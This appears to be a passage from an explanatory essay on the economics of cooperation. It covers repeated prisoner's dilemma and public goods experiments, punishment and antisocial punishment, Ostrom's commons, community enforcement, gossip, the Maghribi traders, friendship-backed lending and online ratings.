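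Two experiments asked players what they expected others to do. *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gill and Rosokha, 2024) found that these beliefs strongly predict who cooperates and grow more accurate with experience. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2024) found that beliefs differ a good deal from person to person but are generally accurate, and that people mostly choose strategies that make sense given what they believe. These findings are discouraging for a group that has started badly. Its members correctly expect others to cheat, so they cheat too, which confirms others' low expectations.

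Chance can therefore decide whether a group ends up cooperating. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder built a simple model in which players change only their opening move, favouring the one that has earned them more. After the first round, pairs who both cooperated tend to keep cooperating, and pairs who both defected tend to keep defecting. If only one player cooperated, each then cooperates about a third of the time. The model predicted cooperation in real sessions at least as well as more complicated methods.

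When the two researchers used it to simulate 10,000 games in a row, cooperation was low if δ was below the risk-dominance threshold and high if δ was well above it. In between, the middle 90% of simulated groups ranged from no cooperation to 79%, although every group had the same rules and the same kind of players. In the real sessions, cooperation tended to rise over time when δ exceeded the threshold by more than 0.15. The merchants' δ of 0.75 is exactly 0.15 above their threshold of 0.6, so a few bad partners in the early years could matter a great deal to their town.

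### Mistrust or miscalculation?

If uncertainty about the partner were the only obstacle to cooperation, people would play almost perfectly once it was removed. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2024), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed it by having people play a computer and telling them it followed grim trigger. Playing a computer also gave them no reason to be kind. With g at 1, the right policy was to always cooperate if the chance of another round was above one half and to always defect if it was below.

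University students cooperated in 10% of first rounds when the chance of another round was 0.1 and in 76% when it was 0.7. Among participants recruited online, the figures were 26% and 74%. Cooperation rose much more with the chance of another round than it does in games between people, so uncertainty about the partner explains part of the failure to cooperate. But even when cooperating was clearly better, about a quarter of first choices were defections, and only 1–2% of participants made no mistakes in 48 choices. Over half went back to cooperating after they had defected, which can only lose money against grim trigger. Others cooperated for a while and then defected in the round they guessed would be the last, though every round, once reached, had the same chance of being the last.

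*Cooperation to the Fullest Extent Possible?* reports an experiment in which cooperation stayed below 50% even after the game was changed so that cooperating no longer meant taking a greater risk on the other player. The paper attributes this partly to how complicated repeated games are to think about.

The newest evidence also points to excessive mistrust. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), most of the 234 participants played a repeated dilemma against an AI chatbot, with a four-in-five chance of another round. The required confidence was 27%. The chatbot opened by cooperating in at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first, but participants who could not talk to it cooperated in only 49% of rounds. Some may have felt free to exploit a machine, but always cheating such a partner earns about 1.5 on the standard scale, while steady cooperation earns 5.

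Anwar and Georgalos also describe a 2026 comparison of people with simple learning algorithms, which have no emotions. Payoffs and the chance that the game would continue affected both in the same way, and the algorithms cooperated even less than people when cooperation was risky. Much of the difficulty of cooperating therefore seems to come from the game itself rather than from who is playing it.

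### What students playing for small sums cannot show

Participants in the 2011 experiment earned about $26 on average. Each point was worth $0.006, so the largest gain from cheating an honest partner was 11 cents, and being cheated cost eight cents. Trusting the wrong person might ruin a real merchant, but it can't ruin anyone in these laboratories. A δ set by a random draw every few seconds may also not feel like one that depends on war, illness and bad harvests.

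Students are also an unusual group. *Strategies of cooperation and punishment among students and clerical workers* (Bigoni, Camera and Casari, 2013) found that students cooperated more than clerical workers in the same repeated task and were less likely to defect unconditionally. But according to the popular science site ZME Science, 56% of inmates at a women's prison in Lower Saxony cooperated in a dilemma played once, against 37% of students. That test was small and used coffee and cigarettes as prizes, so it is weak evidence about prisoners in general, but it suggests that students can cooperate less than other groups as well as more.

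Laboratory experiments also leave out most of what real partners rely on. Players usually can't see each other, ask around, start with a small order or take their business elsewhere. So the experiments are good evidence that people cooperate more when cooperating requires less confidence in the other player, but they don't reliably show how often people are honest in a particular market or neighbourhood.

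### How groups settle on one equilibrium

Real groups often settle on one way of behaving, and the economist Thomas Schelling explained how they might do so in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had not been able to agree on a place or time. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon is a better choice than other hours only because each person can expect the other to think of it. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, an option that stands out enough for everyone to expect everyone else to choose it.

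Focal points most often come from precedent, and people can follow a precedent of cheating just as easily as one of honesty. If carts at the spring fair have always held what the sellers said, a newcomer has good reason to expect that a cart sold as grain holds grain.

Precedent can keep people cooperating for a while after circumstances change. Boczoń and colleagues had people play ten games in pairs and then, without warning, ten in groups of four, where cooperating is much riskier because it pays only if all the others do it too. The players kept cooperating at first, but by the end only 17% did so in the first round. Other participants started in fours and moved to pairs, and their first-round cooperation jumped from 18% to 60% at once. Habit slowed the decline but did little to hold back the recovery, which suggests that a visible change of terms can help a discouraged group start cooperating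 again.

A leader can supply a precedent where there isn't one. Suppose the richest trader in town sends honest goods to everyone for a year. Being cheated costs this trader less than it would cost the others, and each of them now has a reason to believe the chance of honest dealing is above 20%. A leader who can't reward or punish anybody may still be useful, as long as people watch the leader and know that others do too. Schelling saw that the same applies to a mob, whose members need to act at the same moment. If the authorities have removed its leaders, a conspicuous incident can serve as the signal instead.

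Public announcements work partly because everyone can see that everyone else has heard them. If the organiser of the fair privately tells you that the other merchants mean to be honest, you may believe it but still wonder whether they trust you. An announcement in the square settles both questions. A published law can do this too, separately from the effect of its penalties.

Talking beforehand shouldn't help in a single prisoner's dilemma, but it can in the repeated game, by raising players' confidence that the others will cooperate above the level cooperation requires. Boczoń and colleagues tested this in their least cooperative setting, a group of four in which almost nobody opened by cooperating. When the players could exchange messages before each game, 98.8% opened by cooperating, and they cooperated in 80.6% of later choices.

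The researchers then tested the messages again with the chance of another round reduced to one half. This put δ exactly at the threshold, where cooperation makes sense only for a player who is certain that all the others will cooperate. In the first round, 30% cooperated, and 4.4% of later choices were cooperative. Talking can move people to a better equilibrium, but it did very little here, where the cooperative equilibrium barely existed. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, accordingly proposed a separate threshold for players who can talk first, and found it useful for predicting cooperation in the laboratory.

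A single conversation before a game may be enough to establish cooperation. When Anwar and Georgalos let participants chat with the AI before each game, cooperation rose from 49% to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. The chatbot was unusually predictable, so there was little for further talk to repair. They describe an earlier experiment with a similar design, in which talking before play raised cooperation between people by 53 points and more talk during the game raised it further. In their own experiment, participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. People may therefore be more forgiving than grim trigger, even when they have just announced a similar strategy.

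Groups can also reach the better equilibrium without any announcement. Skyrms and the mathematician Robin Pemantle studied a model of the stag hunt in which people return more often to partners with whom they have done well. If people change partners quickly and habits slowly, stag hunters soon find each other and stop hunting with hare hunters. Others notice that the stag hunters are doing better, and stag hunting usually spreads to everyone. If habits change faster than partnerships, most stag hunters give up before they find each other, and everyone usually ends up hunting hares.

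## Free-riding on what a group shares

Two trading partners can punish each other by no longer sending carts. Suppose the merchants of one town want a night watch for their market. The watch protects every stall, including those of merchants who paid nothing. If one merchant refuses to pay, the others can't take away that merchant's protection without dismissing the watch and losing their own.

### The public goods game

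Economists study this problem with the public goods game. Four people get 20 tokens each, and each decides how many to put into a common fund without knowing how many the others will put in. Every token in the fund then pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever contributed it. The group gets back 1.6 tokens for each token contributed, but the contributor gets back only 0.4. The table shows what you would earn as one of the four players.

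| | Others contribute everything | Others contribute nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **You contribute everything** | 32 | 8 |
| **You contribute nothing** | 44 | 20 |

Contributing nothing earns you 12 more in either column. If everyone reasons this way, each earns 20 instead of the 32 they would earn if all contributed, so this is a prisoner's dilemma for four people. The gain from free-riding on the others and the loss from contributing alone are both 12, the same amount that each person gains from full cooperation, so g and ℓ are both 1. If the four play repeatedly, and everyone stops contributing permanently once anyone holds back, the threshold g/(1 + g) is 0.5, the same as for the two merchants.

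A larger group needs less patience to cooperate when the tokens and the return stay the same. Ten people earn 80 each if all contribute and 20 each if nobody does, while a lone free-rider earns 92. Free-riding still gains 12, but it now risks 60 a round, so g is 0.2 and the threshold falls to 1/6.

This calculation suits a night watch, which protects ten stalls about as well as four. It doesn't suit something that members have to divide, such as the catch from a shared boat. If the fund always pays out 1.6 tokens in total for each token contributed, ten members get only 0.16 each. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, note that the threshold then rises with the size of the group. The rise is modest, though. With n members and a return of a to each, the threshold is

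δ ≥ (1 − a) / (a(n − 1)),

which is what you save by holding back one token, divided by what you receive when each of the others contributes one. When the members divide a return of 1.6, the threshold is 0.58 for ten people and stays below 0.625 however large the group becomes.

### Why size still matters

In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) sees no obvious reason why cooperation should be harder in larger groups if everyone can observe everyone else's actions. In a real town, people usually can't see what everyone else does. Suppose the ten players spot a free-rider only one time in ten. Free-riding once still gains g = 0.2 on the standard scale, but the free-rider now loses future cooperation with a probability of only 0.1. The threshold rises from one sixth to g/(g + 0.1), which is two thirds.

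Bad luck makes it even harder to spot a free-rider. If a hundred households pay for the watch and each misses one payment in ten because of illness or a poor week, about ten payments will be missing in a typical month, and seven or thirteen would not be unusual. A household that stops paying on purpose adds at most one to that count. The group could dismiss the watch whenever too many payments were missing, but it would often be punishing itself for bad luck. Wolitzky shows that in a large group such collective punishment works only if people are implausibly patient.

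In a larger group, each member also has to trust more people. Suppose δ is 0.75 and each of the others will either follow grim trigger or never contribute. Contributing in the first round costs you 12 tokens whatever the others do, and it pays off later only if all of them contribute too. In the group of four, you need to be 69% confident in each of the other three. In the group of ten, you need to be 74% confident in each of the other nine, even though the threshold for δ is lower and the chance that all nine contribute only has to be one in fifteen. With a hundred members, you need to be 95% confident in each.

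Laboratory results fit this account. Martínez-Martínez and Normann designed a dilemma in which a player's payoff depended on the share of the others who cooperated, so g, ℓ and the threshold were the same for groups of two, three, four, six and nine. Players could change their choice at any moment in games that lasted a minute on average. They cooperated 57% of the time in pairs and 13% of the time in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three cooperated much more with practice, but groups of four or more did not improve and rarely reached full cooperation. In the version with g and ℓ at 1, the required confidence in each of the other members was 0.2% for a pair and 45% for a group of nine.

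Boczoń and colleagues also changed the number of players while keeping the payoffs and δ the same. After the first round, experienced pairs cooperated 45% of the time and groups of four only 0.6%. The required confidence was 33% for pairs and 69% for groups of four. When the researchers cut the gain from cheating from $9 to $1, the required confidence for groups of four fell to 33%, and their later-round cooperation rose to 41%. The match wasn't perfect, because the groups of four cooperated more than the pairs in the first round. Still, much of the effect of size seems to come from the confidence that a larger group requires.

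Experiments with the public goods game give more mixed results. Martínez-Martínez and Normann describe one with 1,110 people, in groups of 10, 40 and 100, in which larger groups contributed more. In another, groups of eight contributed more than groups of four when the return per token was low, but less when it was high. In most of these games, everyone knew which round would be the last, so they test generosity and habit more than the threat of losing future cooperation. Each token also produces a larger total benefit in a larger group if the return to each member stays the same.

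### Olson and Ostrom

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people in a large group generally won't act on a common interest, because one member's dues make no noticeable difference and the member enjoys the benefit anyway. Many writers had assumed that such groups would act much as one person would. A small group has better prospects, since one member may gain enough to pay for the good alone. A merchant who owns half the stalls might hire the watchman and put up with the free-riders. Olson thought large groups need either compulsion or a private reward for contributors, such as insurance that only union members can buy. He pointed out that few American workers went to union meetings, yet large majorities voted to make union membership compulsory. That makes sense if each worker wants a union and doubts that the others will pay for one.

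The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied with evidence from working commons in *Governing the Commons* (1990). People free-ride on a shared pasture by taking too much from it. Holding back is much like contributing, because one person gives something up and all the others benefit. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the common pasture in summer than they could feed through the winter. The official who fined offenders kept half of each fine. On the irrigated land around Valencia, farmers took water in turns, so each had a reason to watch the farmer ahead of them.

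Ostrom found that the commons that lasted shared several features. It was clear who could use them, and the users had a say in the rules. The people who watched for cheating were users themselves or answered to the users. Penalties started small and grew with repeated offences, and users could settle disputes easily. These arrangements reduce the two difficulties that large groups face, because a farmer who can see that the neighbours obey the rules doesn't have to trust that they do.

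Ostrom's cases involved between 50 and 15,000 people, so Olson was wrong if he meant that only outside compulsion or private rewards can keep a sizeable group cooperating. But Ostrom chose many of the cases because they had survived for centuries, and she also described fisheries and groundwater basins whose users had failed to limit how much they took. Her book shows that self-government is possible, but not how often it works. The users of a pasture or a canal are also easier to identify than the people who benefit from clean air.

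### Punishing free-riders

In a group without fines like Törbel's, members can respond to a free-rider only by holding back too, which also hurts those who contributed. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested what happens when people can punish each other individually. They had 112 students play the four-person game described above for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the rounds with punishment, everyone saw what the others had contributed and could give them penalty points. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher one token, and ten points cost 30.

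Everyone knew which round was the last. Selfish players would not pay to punish in that round, so they would have no reason to contribute in it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first, as it did for merchants who knew the date of their last deal. People also could not build a reputation, because the screen listed the other members' contributions in a new random order each round.

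Without punishment, students who stayed in the same group contributed 7.5 tokens on average and only 3.2 in the last round. With punishment, they contributed 17 on average and 18.2 in the last round, when more than four fifths of them gave everything. Even when the researchers reshuffled the groups at random every round, so that a student would almost certainly not face the same three people in the next one, punishment raised the average contribution from 3.7 to 11.5. A student in a stable group who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received nearly seven punishment points and so lost about two thirds of that round's earnings.

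Without punishment, contributions can decline even if most people aren't selfish. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, trace the decline to people who are willing to contribute if others do, but want to give somewhat less than the others. Suppose everyone gives 10 tokens in the first round and nine tenths of the previous round's average in each later round. By the tenth round they give 3.9 tokens, although nobody set out to free-ride.

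Higher contributions don't necessarily leave people better off, because punishment destroys tokens on both sides. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues measured the effects of punishment on contributions and earnings in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), which reports one of the largest experiments of this kind. They recruited 7,100 people online for 360 versions of the game, with 2 to 20 players and 1 to 30 rounds, and varied 14 features at once. In the first wave of experiments, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what people had. But earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what people earn if nobody contributes and 1 is what they earn if everybody does. In the second wave, earnings fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68.

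The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages. In one group of similar games in the first wave, punishment cut earnings from 0.78 to 0.44, and in another it raised them from 0.56 to 0.80. The best predictor of its effect was whether players could talk to each other. Punishment also worked differently in longer games, but how differently depended on whether players could talk. Talking isn't essential, since Fehr and Gächter's students reached nearly full contributions without it. But penalties may be easier to understand, and less often needed, when people can first say what they expect of each other.

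### When people punish contributors

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Each group of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. A penalty point cost the punisher one token and took three from the target. The table gives the average contribution, out of 20 tokens, in eight of the cities.

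| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no clear difference in the other five. The gap in contributions between the highest and lowest cities was 6.6 tokens without punishment and 12.3 with it. Students in Muscat contributed more than students in Boston only when punishment was unavailable.

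The cities differed little in how harshly people punished free-riders, but a great deal in how often people punished others who had contributed at least as much as they had, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. In some cities, people punished contributors as much as free-riders. Contributions were lower in cities with more antisocial punishment (a correlation of −0.90). Revenge seems to be part of the reason for it, because in many cities people who had been punished in one round punished contributors more in the next. Nobody knew who had punished them, but a free-rider could guess that it was a contributor.

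Students punished contributors more in countries where the rule of law is weak and where people are more willing to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare-dodging. Sixteen groups of students are a small sample for comparing societies, and the results don't show causation. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* reports an experiment in which the researchers controlled how many players cooperated. People punished cooperators more when cooperation was common, the opposite of the pattern across cities. This result makes it less likely that low contributions lead people to punish contributors. It makes it more likely that such punishment discourages contributions, or that something else, such as weak courts, causes both the punishment and the low contributions.

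How well punishment works also depends on the structure of the shared project. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) compares two games played in Valencia. In the standard game, punishment did little good because people used it against contributors. In the other, everyone's return depended on the lowest contribution in the group, as when one weak section of a flood bank lets in the water. This game resembles a stag hunt, because a low contributor gains nothing from the generosity of others and no one wants to give less than the rest. People punished less in this game, rarely punished contributors, and ended up much better off. Punishment therefore seems to work better when it corrects a mistake that everyone regrets than when it takes away an advantage someone gained by giving less.

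Punishment also has to be reliable. *The cost of noise* reports online experiments in which chance affected the outcome of punishments. People spent more on punishing, more of it fell on contributors, and cooperation did not improve.

### Who pays to punish

Suppose you pay three tokens to take nine from a free-rider in one of the 16 cities, and the free-rider contributes all 20 tokens in the next round. You get eight tokens from that contribution, and so does each of the other two contributors, who paid nothing. You would have saved your three tokens if one of them had punished the free-rider instead. Punishment is itself a public good, and game theorists call the temptation to leave it to others the second-order free-rider problem. The group could punish members who fail to punish, but somebody would have to pay for that too.

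One answer is that many people want to punish and don't weigh what they lose by it. Students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment reported strong anger at free-riders, and Fehr and Henrich describe a large body of evidence that a substantial fraction of people punish unfairness even in anonymous single meetings with strangers. In a model that Fehr and Gächter cite, a minority of fair-minded people can get everyone to contribute if they are able to punish. When the threat of punishment works, people also lose little by it, since there are no free-riders to punish. But people don't always direct their anger at free-riders, and some in Athens and Muscat punished contributors.

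Groups can also discourage free-riding with punishments that require little sacrifice from the punisher. Refusing to help or trade with a free-rider can even save the punisher money. Fehr and Gächter quote an account of the British miners' strike of 1984, in which strikers expelled strike-breakers from football teams, bands and choirs and boycotted shops and cinemas. A football team that expels a good player loses something, but far less than a player who loses every friend in the village. This kind of punishment requires people to know who has cheated, and it is strongest where they share many activities.

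People who keep meeting can also treat a failure to punish as an offence. Fudenberg and Maskin's harsher threats work this way. Here too, members must be able to see who did what and agree on which penalties were deserved.

Finally, a group can pay someone to punish. Törbel's official had a personal reason to catch offenders, and the merchants' watchman gets a wage whether or not a given merchant wants to chase thieves that night. Members can still free-ride by not contributing to the wage, but collecting a fixed charge is easier than persuading people to confront their neighbours. Herrmann and colleagues see the damage done by punishing contributors as another reason modern societies leave punishment to the state. Even then, the state relies on volunteers, because someone who reports a theft to the police gives up an afternoon and the whole street benefits.

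### Schools and wells in Kenya

In rural western Kenya, parents' fees and local donations helped pay for primary schools. To collect what was owed, school committees had to press parents who were behind on payments. A committee member who did this risked a quarrel, while the money benefited every child in the school.

Miguel (1999), in *Ethnic diversity, mobility and school funding*, studied 97 of these schools. Those in ethnically mixed areas raised less money locally and had fewer desks, latrines and classrooms per pupil. Miguel and Gugerty (2004), in *Ethnic Diversity, Social Sanctions, and Public Goods in Kenya*, looked for the reason. The mix of groups in each area came from old and stable patterns of land settlement, so it is less likely that bad schools had caused the mix. They confirmed the difference in funding and found suggestive evidence that people in mixed areas took worse care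 of their wells.

The minutes of the school committees help to explain the difference. In mixed areas, committees were less likely to urge parents who owed fees to pay, or to ask the village chief to visit them. Miguel and Gugerty argue that people can shame and exclude members of their own group, with whom they share relatives, news and favours, but have little power over members of another. Wolitzky points out that their model assumes this difference instead of deriving it from who knows whom and who meets whom. The minutes also don't prove that mixed areas had less money because their committees put less pressure on parents.

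In *Why Does Ethnic Diversity Undermine Public Goods Provision?*, Habyarimana and colleagues (2007) compared explanations in Kampala, Uganda, for why people might cooperate more within their own ethnic group. Members of the same group might want the same things, care more about each other, work together more easily or expect punishment for letting each other down. In one game, each player divided a sum of money with someone who had no say. Players were as generous to outsiders as to their own group when the recipient could not tell who had divided the money, but gave more to their own group when the recipient could see who the player was. Players behaved similarly in a prisoner's dilemma with a third person who could punish them.

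These results are evidence against the idea that people simply care more about their own group. The researchers also found no evidence that shared tastes were important, and only weak evidence that members of the same group work together more productively. The remaining explanation is that people expect their own group to hold them to account. Being seen affected players' choices even though the recipient in the first game could not punish them within the game, so players seem to have brought this expectation from everyday life.

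In *Collective Action in Diverse Sierra Leone Communities*, however, Glennerster, Miguel and Rothenberg found that ethnically mixed communities in Sierra Leone did no worse than others at providing local public goods after the civil war. They used the 1963 census to allow for the possibility that people had since moved to places with better services. If the Kenyan explanation is right, neighbours in Sierra Leone must have had some way to hold each other to account across ethnic lines, or some other reason to contribute.

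## Cooperation among strangers

Every threat so far depends on the same people meeting again. Suppose the merchants stop trading in fixed pairs and go to a large fair, where each trades with a different, randomly chosen person every time. A merchant who passes off chaff as grain will probably never see that buyer again, so losing the buyer's business is no punishment. Honesty can be profitable only if other people respond to the fraud.

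### Contagion

In 1992 the economist Michihiro Kandori showed that other people's responses can be enough to sustain cooperation even if nobody recognises anybody. Pei (2023) sets out the argument in *Lecture 16*. In every round, N people pair off at random and play the prisoner's dilemma. Players see what their own partner does, but not who the partner is or what happens in other pairs. Everyone deals honestly until a partner cheats, then cheats everybody from the next round on. Game theorists call this version of grim trigger a contagion strategy.

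Suppose 100 merchants follow this strategy and you cheat in the first round. In the second round two people cheat, you and your victim. Each of you probably meets an honest partner, and those two start cheating in the third round, which makes four cheats. The number roughly doubles each round until cheats start meeting each other. About half the merchants are cheating by the seventh round and nearly all by the tenth. At first you earn close to 2 a deal instead of 1, but eventually you earn nothing.

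With g at 1, this is enough to keep you honest if δ is about 0.9 or more, compared with 0.5 for two merchants who always trade with each other. A bigger fair requires only a little more patience, because multiplying the number of merchants by ten adds just three or four rounds to the spread. The threshold is about 0.93 for a thousand merchants and 0.97 for a million.

But victims may not want to punish. If your partner cheats you in the first round, you can be fairly sure that hardly anyone else is cheating yet. Staying honest slows the collapse, so if you are patient you may prefer to put up with the loss. Kandori could rule this out only when ℓ, the loss from being cheated, is large enough to make honesty too dangerous for a victim. In a big community, ℓ has to be implausibly large.

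Glenn Ellison solved this problem in 1994 by making the punishment milder. In his solution, the steward of the fair draws a ball from an urn after each round, and a white ball means an amnesty, after which everyone deals honestly again. Ellison noticed that the more people are already cheating, the less difference one more cheat makes. The steward can therefore set the chance of an amnesty so that a merchant who has seen only honesty is just willing to stay honest, while a victim prefers to cheat because he knows the collapse has already begun. In a fair of 100 merchants with δ at 0.95, that chance is about 6% a round. Ellison also found a way to do without the urn, in which the merchants treat each weekday as a separate fair, so that a fraud on a Monday affects only later Mondays.

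An amnesty also lets cooperation at the fair recover from accidents, if they are rare. If each of 100 merchants has a 1% chance of delivering spoiled goods by mistake, at least one does so in about 63% of rounds, and the fair barely has time to recover before the next accident. Kandori suspected that we seldom see such customs because they are this fragile and harm innocent people.

Contagion works less well between buyers and sellers. The first buyer to receive chaff has no reason to boycott the other sellers, because they are probably still honest and she would only miss out on good purchases. Joyee Deb and Julio González-Díaz showed that a large community of patient people can solve this problem by leaving early frauds unpunished for a long time. When the punishment starts, a buyer who has seen a fraud can assume that many others have too. Real markets seem unlikely to arrive at this arrangement.

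### A few people who always cheat

Ellison warned that contagion strategies would fail if even one player were "crazy" and always cheated, because this person would set off a new collapse after every amnesty. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved a much stronger result in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*. If each person independently has a small chance of being someone who always cheats, cooperation among anonymous people disappears as the population grows, whatever strategies the others use and however patient they are.

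Suppose a fair has 10,000 merchants, each with a 1% chance of being a habitual cheat. There will be about 100 habitual cheats, though 90 or 110 would not be surprising. If an ordinary merchant decides to cheat in every deal, the fair looks to everyone else exactly as it would with one more habitual cheat. If trade collapses whenever there are more than 100 cheats, the merchant's decision matters only when exactly 100 others are cheats, which has about a 4% chance. Otherwise the decision doesn't affect whether trade survives, and the merchant does better by cheating. Every ordinary merchant can reason like this, so almost none of them stay honest.

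*Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky 2020), an earlier version of the paper, gives a formula for how much cooperation can survive. If g and ℓ are both 1, the merchants in this fair can earn on average at most about 8% of what they would earn if everyone were honest. In a fair of a million merchants, the limit is below 1%. Cooperation is difficult because the merchants don't know how many habitual cheats there are. If everyone knew that there were exactly 100, the merchants could respond to a 101st cheat.

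One solution is to trade in smaller groups. Suppose that a single habitual cheat ruins a group and that each merchant gains in proportion to the number of possible partners. If each member has a 1% chance of being a cheat, a group of 50 has a 61% chance of containing none, a group of 100 has a 37% chance, and a group of 200 has a 13% chance. Multiplying each size by its chance gives about 30, 37 and 27, so the best size is about 100, or one divided by the proportion of cheats. Even very patient people may therefore keep to small groups, because they can't rule out a few cheats in a larger one.

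### Knowing who is who

Most people can recognise someone who has cheated them before. If the merchants know each other by sight, each can follow grim trigger separately with every other merchant, so a habitual cheat spoils only his own dealings. But any two merchants meet only once in N − 1 rounds on average. If you cheat a partner, you gain g now and lose an honest profit of 1 each time you would have met that partner again. Honesty pays when

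g ≤ δ / ((1 − δ)(N − 1)).

With two people, this condition is the same as the earlier threshold, δ ≥ g/(1 + g). If g = 1 and δ = 0.9, it allows a fair of at most 10 merchants, although contagion could keep 100 honest at the same δ if there were no habitual cheats. If δ = 0.99, the limit rises to 100 merchants. In general, (1 − δ)N must be small, so each pair must expect to meet again within the time they care about.

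*Communication and Community Enforcement* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that in populations with a few habitual cheats, merchants who only watch what their partners do can't cooperate at all if (1 − δ)N is large. In each round, a merchant learns only whether their current partner cheated. Keeping track of N people therefore takes a number of rounds roughly proportional to N, so punishment comes too late to deter anyone. Announcing the general level of honesty after each round, or revealing the latest deals of ten merchants picked at random, would not help much.

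### Gossip

Cooperation becomes possible again if partners can talk before they trade. In the simplest version, each merchant keeps a blacklist of people believed to have cheated an honest merchant. Partners share their lists when they meet, and everyone cheats anyone on their list. News of a fraud then spreads about as fast as contagion did, reaching nearly everyone in a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of N. Merchants at a fair of a million people therefore have to care about a few dozen rounds instead of a million. They also punish only the cheat, so everyone else can go on trading.

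These lists are a rough solution because they fail in the unlikely event that a large part of the population always cheats. Sugaya and Wolitzky also constructed a more complicated arrangement in which people cooperate only after learning that enough of the others are honest. They showed that no arrangement can work unless people can pass on some information about a substantial fraction of the population individually, rather than only the fact that many people cheat.

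Merchants also need a reason to tell the truth. Ali and Miller (2021), in *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, found that if both sides of a deal are tempted to cheat, merchants will report cheats honestly only when the volume of trade is low. If only one side is tempted, the need for honest reporting doesn't limit trade. It therefore helps if one side goes first, or if something outside the market guarantees that side's performance.

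Cooperation also depends on the route that news takes. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) models people who can watch and talk only to their neighbours. Patient people in this model can sustain the full range of outcomes in the folk theorem only if removing any one person would leave everyone else connected. For example, if two towns hear of each other through a single carter, he can invent frauds or keep quiet about them, but a second carter on a separate road would let each town compare the two men's reports.

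Deb (2020), in *Cooperation and Community Responsibility*, showed that patient strangers can cooperate if they announce a name before each deal, even one that nobody can check, and hold a cheat's whole community responsible. This gives people a reason to keep their neighbours honest, though innocent neighbours also suffer.

### The Maghribi traders

The best-known historical example of cooperation through gossip is a group of Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Their letters survived in the Geniza, a storeroom in a Cairo synagogue. An agent selling goods in Sicily for a merchant in Egypt could easily keep part of the money and blame a bad market. The economic historian Avner Greif argued that the merchants shared news of dishonest agents and that none of them would hire the culprit again. Klein (2008), in *Did Avner Greif Misread the Geniza Documents?*,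 summarises Greif's account as saying that the merchants relied on close social ties, repeated dealings and careful records, without help from the state.

In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, first circulated in 2008, Edwards and Ogilvie re-examined the documents and rejected this account. They argued that none of the examples offered as evidence shows that such a coalition existed, and that the traders used the courts to enforce agreements with their agents. Some traders did form a network of trusted associates, which helped to keep people honest.

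Greif (2008), in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, replied with a quantitative study of the letters. He concluded that the law played only a marginal role in disciplining agents, and objected that the court cases Edwards and Ogilvie cited mostly concerned other matters, such as the estates of dead traders. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, still held that shared reputation was particularly important among the Maghribis. In his account, Genoese merchants relied more on courts and on the threat of losing a single partner.

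Both sides agree that a trader's reputation affected who would deal with him, but they disagree about how widely merchants shunned a cheat and how often they needed the courts. The letters are therefore good evidence that reputation can support trade between distant ports, but weaker evidence that it can do so without courts.

### Borrowing from a friend of a friend

Besides spreading gossip about cheats, friends can make strangers willing to deal with someone. Wolitzky's survey describes a 2009 study by Dean Karlan and colleagues of lending in two shantytowns in Lima, Peru. Suppose you want to borrow from Rosa, whom you barely know, but your cousin is a friend of hers and vouches for you. In their model, if you don't repay, you lose your cousin's friendship and your cousin loses Rosa's. If your tie with your cousin is worth 80 and your cousin's tie with Rosa is worth 30, you can credibly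 promise to repay up to 30, the value of the weaker tie. A separate route through a neighbour can add to this amount, up to the value of that route's weakest tie.

Karlan and colleagues asked several hundred residents to name up to ten people they spent the most time with, and the friends who had lent them money in the past year. They used time spent together to measure the value of each friendship. Direct and indirect ties mattered about equally for borrowing, and the importance of an indirect route depended largely on its weakest tie, as the model predicts. Affection may also lead people who spend time together to lend to each other, but it doesn't easily explain why the weakest tie in a chain matters so much. The model assumes that a default ends friendships, so the study doesn't show how often people actually end a friendship over a default.

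### Ratings and records

Online markets replace friends and gossip with a public record. A buyer and a seller on eBay may live thousands of miles apart and deal with each other only once, and the law gets involved only in the worst cases. A seller who sends a broken camera risks a bad rating that every later buyer can see. Wolitzky cites a large literature showing that rating systems work in practice, but they have two weaknesses.

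A seller with a ruined record can come back under a new name, so no punishment can leave a cheater worse off than a newcomer. The usual remedy is to treat newcomers a little badly. In a model by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, newcomers always deal honestly while established traders sometimes cheat them, which gives traders a reason not to start over under a new name.

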